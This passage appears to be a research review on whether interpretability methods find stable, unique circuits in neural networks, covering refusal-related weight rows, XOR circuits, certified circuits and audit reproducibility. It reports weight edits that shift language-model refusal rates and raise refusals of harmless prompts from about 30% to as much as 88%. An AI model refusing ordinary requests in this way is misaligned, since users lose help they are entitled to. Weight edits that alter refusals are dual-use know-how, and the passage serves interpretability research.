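LRP and integrated gradients achieved similar results with largely different rows. For hate-related requests, the Jaccard index between their top 1% of rows was 0.059, so they shared about 11% of those rows. Across all four models and five kinds of harm, the index was between 0.03 and 0.06, compared with about 0.005 for LRP and a random list.

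The choice of rows mattered in this experiment. When Eswar and colleagues replaced LRP's rows with random ones from the same layers, the refusal rate fell from 81% to 27% for hate and from 77% to 0.3% for medical requests. They report this control only for LRP in Llama-3.1-8B, so the evidence that the choice matters is weaker for integrated gradients.

They conclude that refusal depends on a redundant subspace, in which many sets of rows are sufficient. "Redundant" here may simply mean that many rows make small contributions to one total. Suppose ten rows each push towards compliance by 1, and everything else pushes towards refusal by 6. The model complies, because 10 is more than 6. Removing any five rows makes it refuse, so two methods can choose completely different sets of five and both succeed. If the rows instead backed each other up, removing only one of two backups would have left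 compliance intact.

The edits were also fairly imprecise. On a benchmark of harmless prompts that look harmful, refusals rose from about 30% to between 57% and 88%. The edits for hate and crime also lowered accuracy on a mathematics test by 22 to 34 percentage points. There are probably more ways to make a model refuse too much than to make it refuse only harmful requests, so some of the apparent redundancy could come from counting edits that cause excessive refusal as successes.

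### Is there a single right set?

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if enough data would determine it uniquely. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether the usual criteria identify a unique circuit in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network is small enough that they could test every subnetwork by itself, and 85 gave the right answer every time.

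Méloux and colleagues then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as "and" or "or". They found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit. The median number of interpretations for a whole network grew from 38 with two neurons in each hidden layer to 910,000 with five. None of the networks had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but not to one.

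The count of 85 probably overstates the problem for anyone looking for a small set, because adding an idle connection to a working circuit gives another working circuit. A size limit would rule out many of these padded versions. However, Méloux and colleagues report that sparsity did not single out one explanation in their experiments, and they question whether one extra node is a good enough reason to reject a completely different explanation. The networks in these experiments are tiny, and they acknowledge that larger models trained on complex data may behave differently. Still, in a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers alone.

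Whether this matters depends on the purpose. Any set of units that works is enough for predicting or controlling a behaviour, but if several incompatible accounts pass the same tests, that is a problem for someone who wants to know how the network computes its answer.

A lack of identifiability also differs from instability. In their later study of resampling, Méloux and colleagues point out that some of the variation between selections could come from small samples or approximation errors and might disappear with better estimates. A lack of identifiability would remain even with unlimited data, and it can exist without instability. For example, a search with a fixed rule for breaking ties would return the same one of the 85 XOR circuits every time, and its output would not reveal the other 84.

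### The case for demanding stability

Some researchers argue that a circuit that changes when its examples change has probably captured accidents of those examples. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, say that such a circuit can't be expected to work on new kinds of data. Their remedy is to run a search on many random subsets of the examples and keep only the units that it selects almost every time. If the search deletes each example with probability $p$ and a unit needs more than a share $\tau$ of the votes, the decision about that unit will, with high confidence, survive up to

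$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p}\right\rfloor$$

changes to the dataset, where a change adds, removes or replaces one example. With $p=0.9$ and $\tau=0.95$, $r$ is 5.

The guarantee covers only whether the decision would stay the same. A magnitude ranking would pass perfectly even if it picked the wrong units, since every vote would be identical. The filtered circuits also worked better, which is stronger evidence that the selection is correct. In image models, accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of pictures improved by up to 56% with up to 41% fewer neurons. In GPT-2 small, the circuits needed up to 80% fewer connections for the same or better accuracy. Removing unstable units can therefore help when the underlying method is already reasonably accurate.

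But circuits that differ can still work on each other's data. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tested five Pythia models on copying a word from earlier in a sequence. It drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to common, plus a mixed sample, and searched for a circuit three times in each of these five conditions. Average overlap between circuits from different bands ranged from 0.37 in the largest model to 0.76 in the smallest, and was only slightly higher between repeated searches within one band. The study then added the connections found for only one band to those common to all five conditions. These additions helped the other bands 81% to 97% as much as their own.

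This result is more convincing because the same tests correctly detected a difference in a known case, where the researchers had trained small transformers to follow two rules that used different components. A smaller experiment on subject-verb agreement also found circuits that differed but transferred well. However, transfer wasn't always complete. In the largest model, circuits found with common words were 72% accurate on rarer words, compared with 92% in the other direction.

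The strongest reply is Mahale's argument in *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) that an audit is useful only if two auditors reach the same conclusion. Mahale considers circuits as evidence in the technical documents that EU law requires for high-risk AI systems. For the name task in GPT-2 small, Mahale ran 15,840 combinations of published settings, of which 7,561 produced a circuit. The median Jaccard index between pairs of circuits was 0.04. Almost half of the circuits were mainly in the early layers, and 44% were mainly in the late ones.

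Mahale also tested whether these circuits were interchangeable by checking whether they got the same sentences right. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.015. This result is hard to compare with the copying experiment, which it appears to contradict, because the two studies used very different collections of circuits. Mahale's ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections, and a circuit of 10 connections can't have a Jaccard index above 0.001 with one of 10,000. Accuracy ranged from 51% to 95% depending on size, so many of the circuits barely performed the task and were not serious rival explanations. The copying experiment used one search method and mostly compared circuits that kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy.

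Differences in circuit size don't explain all of the disagreement. Among circuits of equal size, 27% of pairs still led to different conclusions about whether the behaviour was mainly in early, middle or late layers, compared with 38% for random circuits of the same sizes. The disagreement came from settings such as the metric and the reference value, and changing the sample of sentences contributed almost nothing.

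Researchers can therefore reasonably avoid calling a selection "the mechanism" if it changes under equally defensible settings. The selection may still work, and they can describe it as one set that is sufficient under the stated settings. Eswar and colleagues take this position on their own rows and do not claim that the rows are necessary or unique.

### Telling noise, backups and errors apart

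Tests on the overlap between repeated selections can show why they differ. Suppose one run selects neurons A and B, and another selects A and C. The Jaccard index is 1/3 in each of the following cases, but the behaviour responds differently when everything outside the listed set is off:

| What the behaviour needs | Only A and B on | Only A and C on | Only A on |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | Works | Works | Works |
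| A, and either B or C | Works | Works | Fails |
| A and B | Works | Fails | Fails |

In the first case, B and C are noise near the cut-off. In the second, they are backups, and in the third, the second run's selection is wrong. This test should use new sentences, because an incorrect set may still work on the examples used to select it.

Keeping only the units that every run selects can also fail in the second case. If B and C each appear in half of the runs, this rule removes both and leaves a set that doesn't work. The copying experiment shows a similar effect. Connections common to all five conditions recovered only 14% to 71% of the circuits' accuracy, while those shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% in every model except the smallest.

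If you remove every unit that any run selected and the behaviour survives, the network can still produce it with other units.

The union of two selections is larger than either one and the intersection is smaller, so any comparison between them must account for size. In the audit, zeroing only the rows that both LRP and integrated gradients placed in their lowest 30% gave a perplexity of 10.7 on Llama-3.1-8B, almost the same as the intact model. The published overlaps imply that this intersection contains about 20% of all rows. Zeroing the lowest 20% of the consensus ranking gave 30.0; the consensus ranking's 66.1 is not comparable because it came from removing more rows. Agreement between the two methods therefore seems to identify rows that are safe to remove, although a better test would compare the intersection with random subsets of the same size from each method's list.

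Eswar and colleagues also suggest that rows on which the two methods disagree carry a stronger signal, because zeroing the rows that only LRP ranked low gave 28.0. But that set should contain only about 10% of all rows, and zeroing the lowest 10% of the consensus ranking gave 16.2, so the advantage disappears when the sets are the same size.
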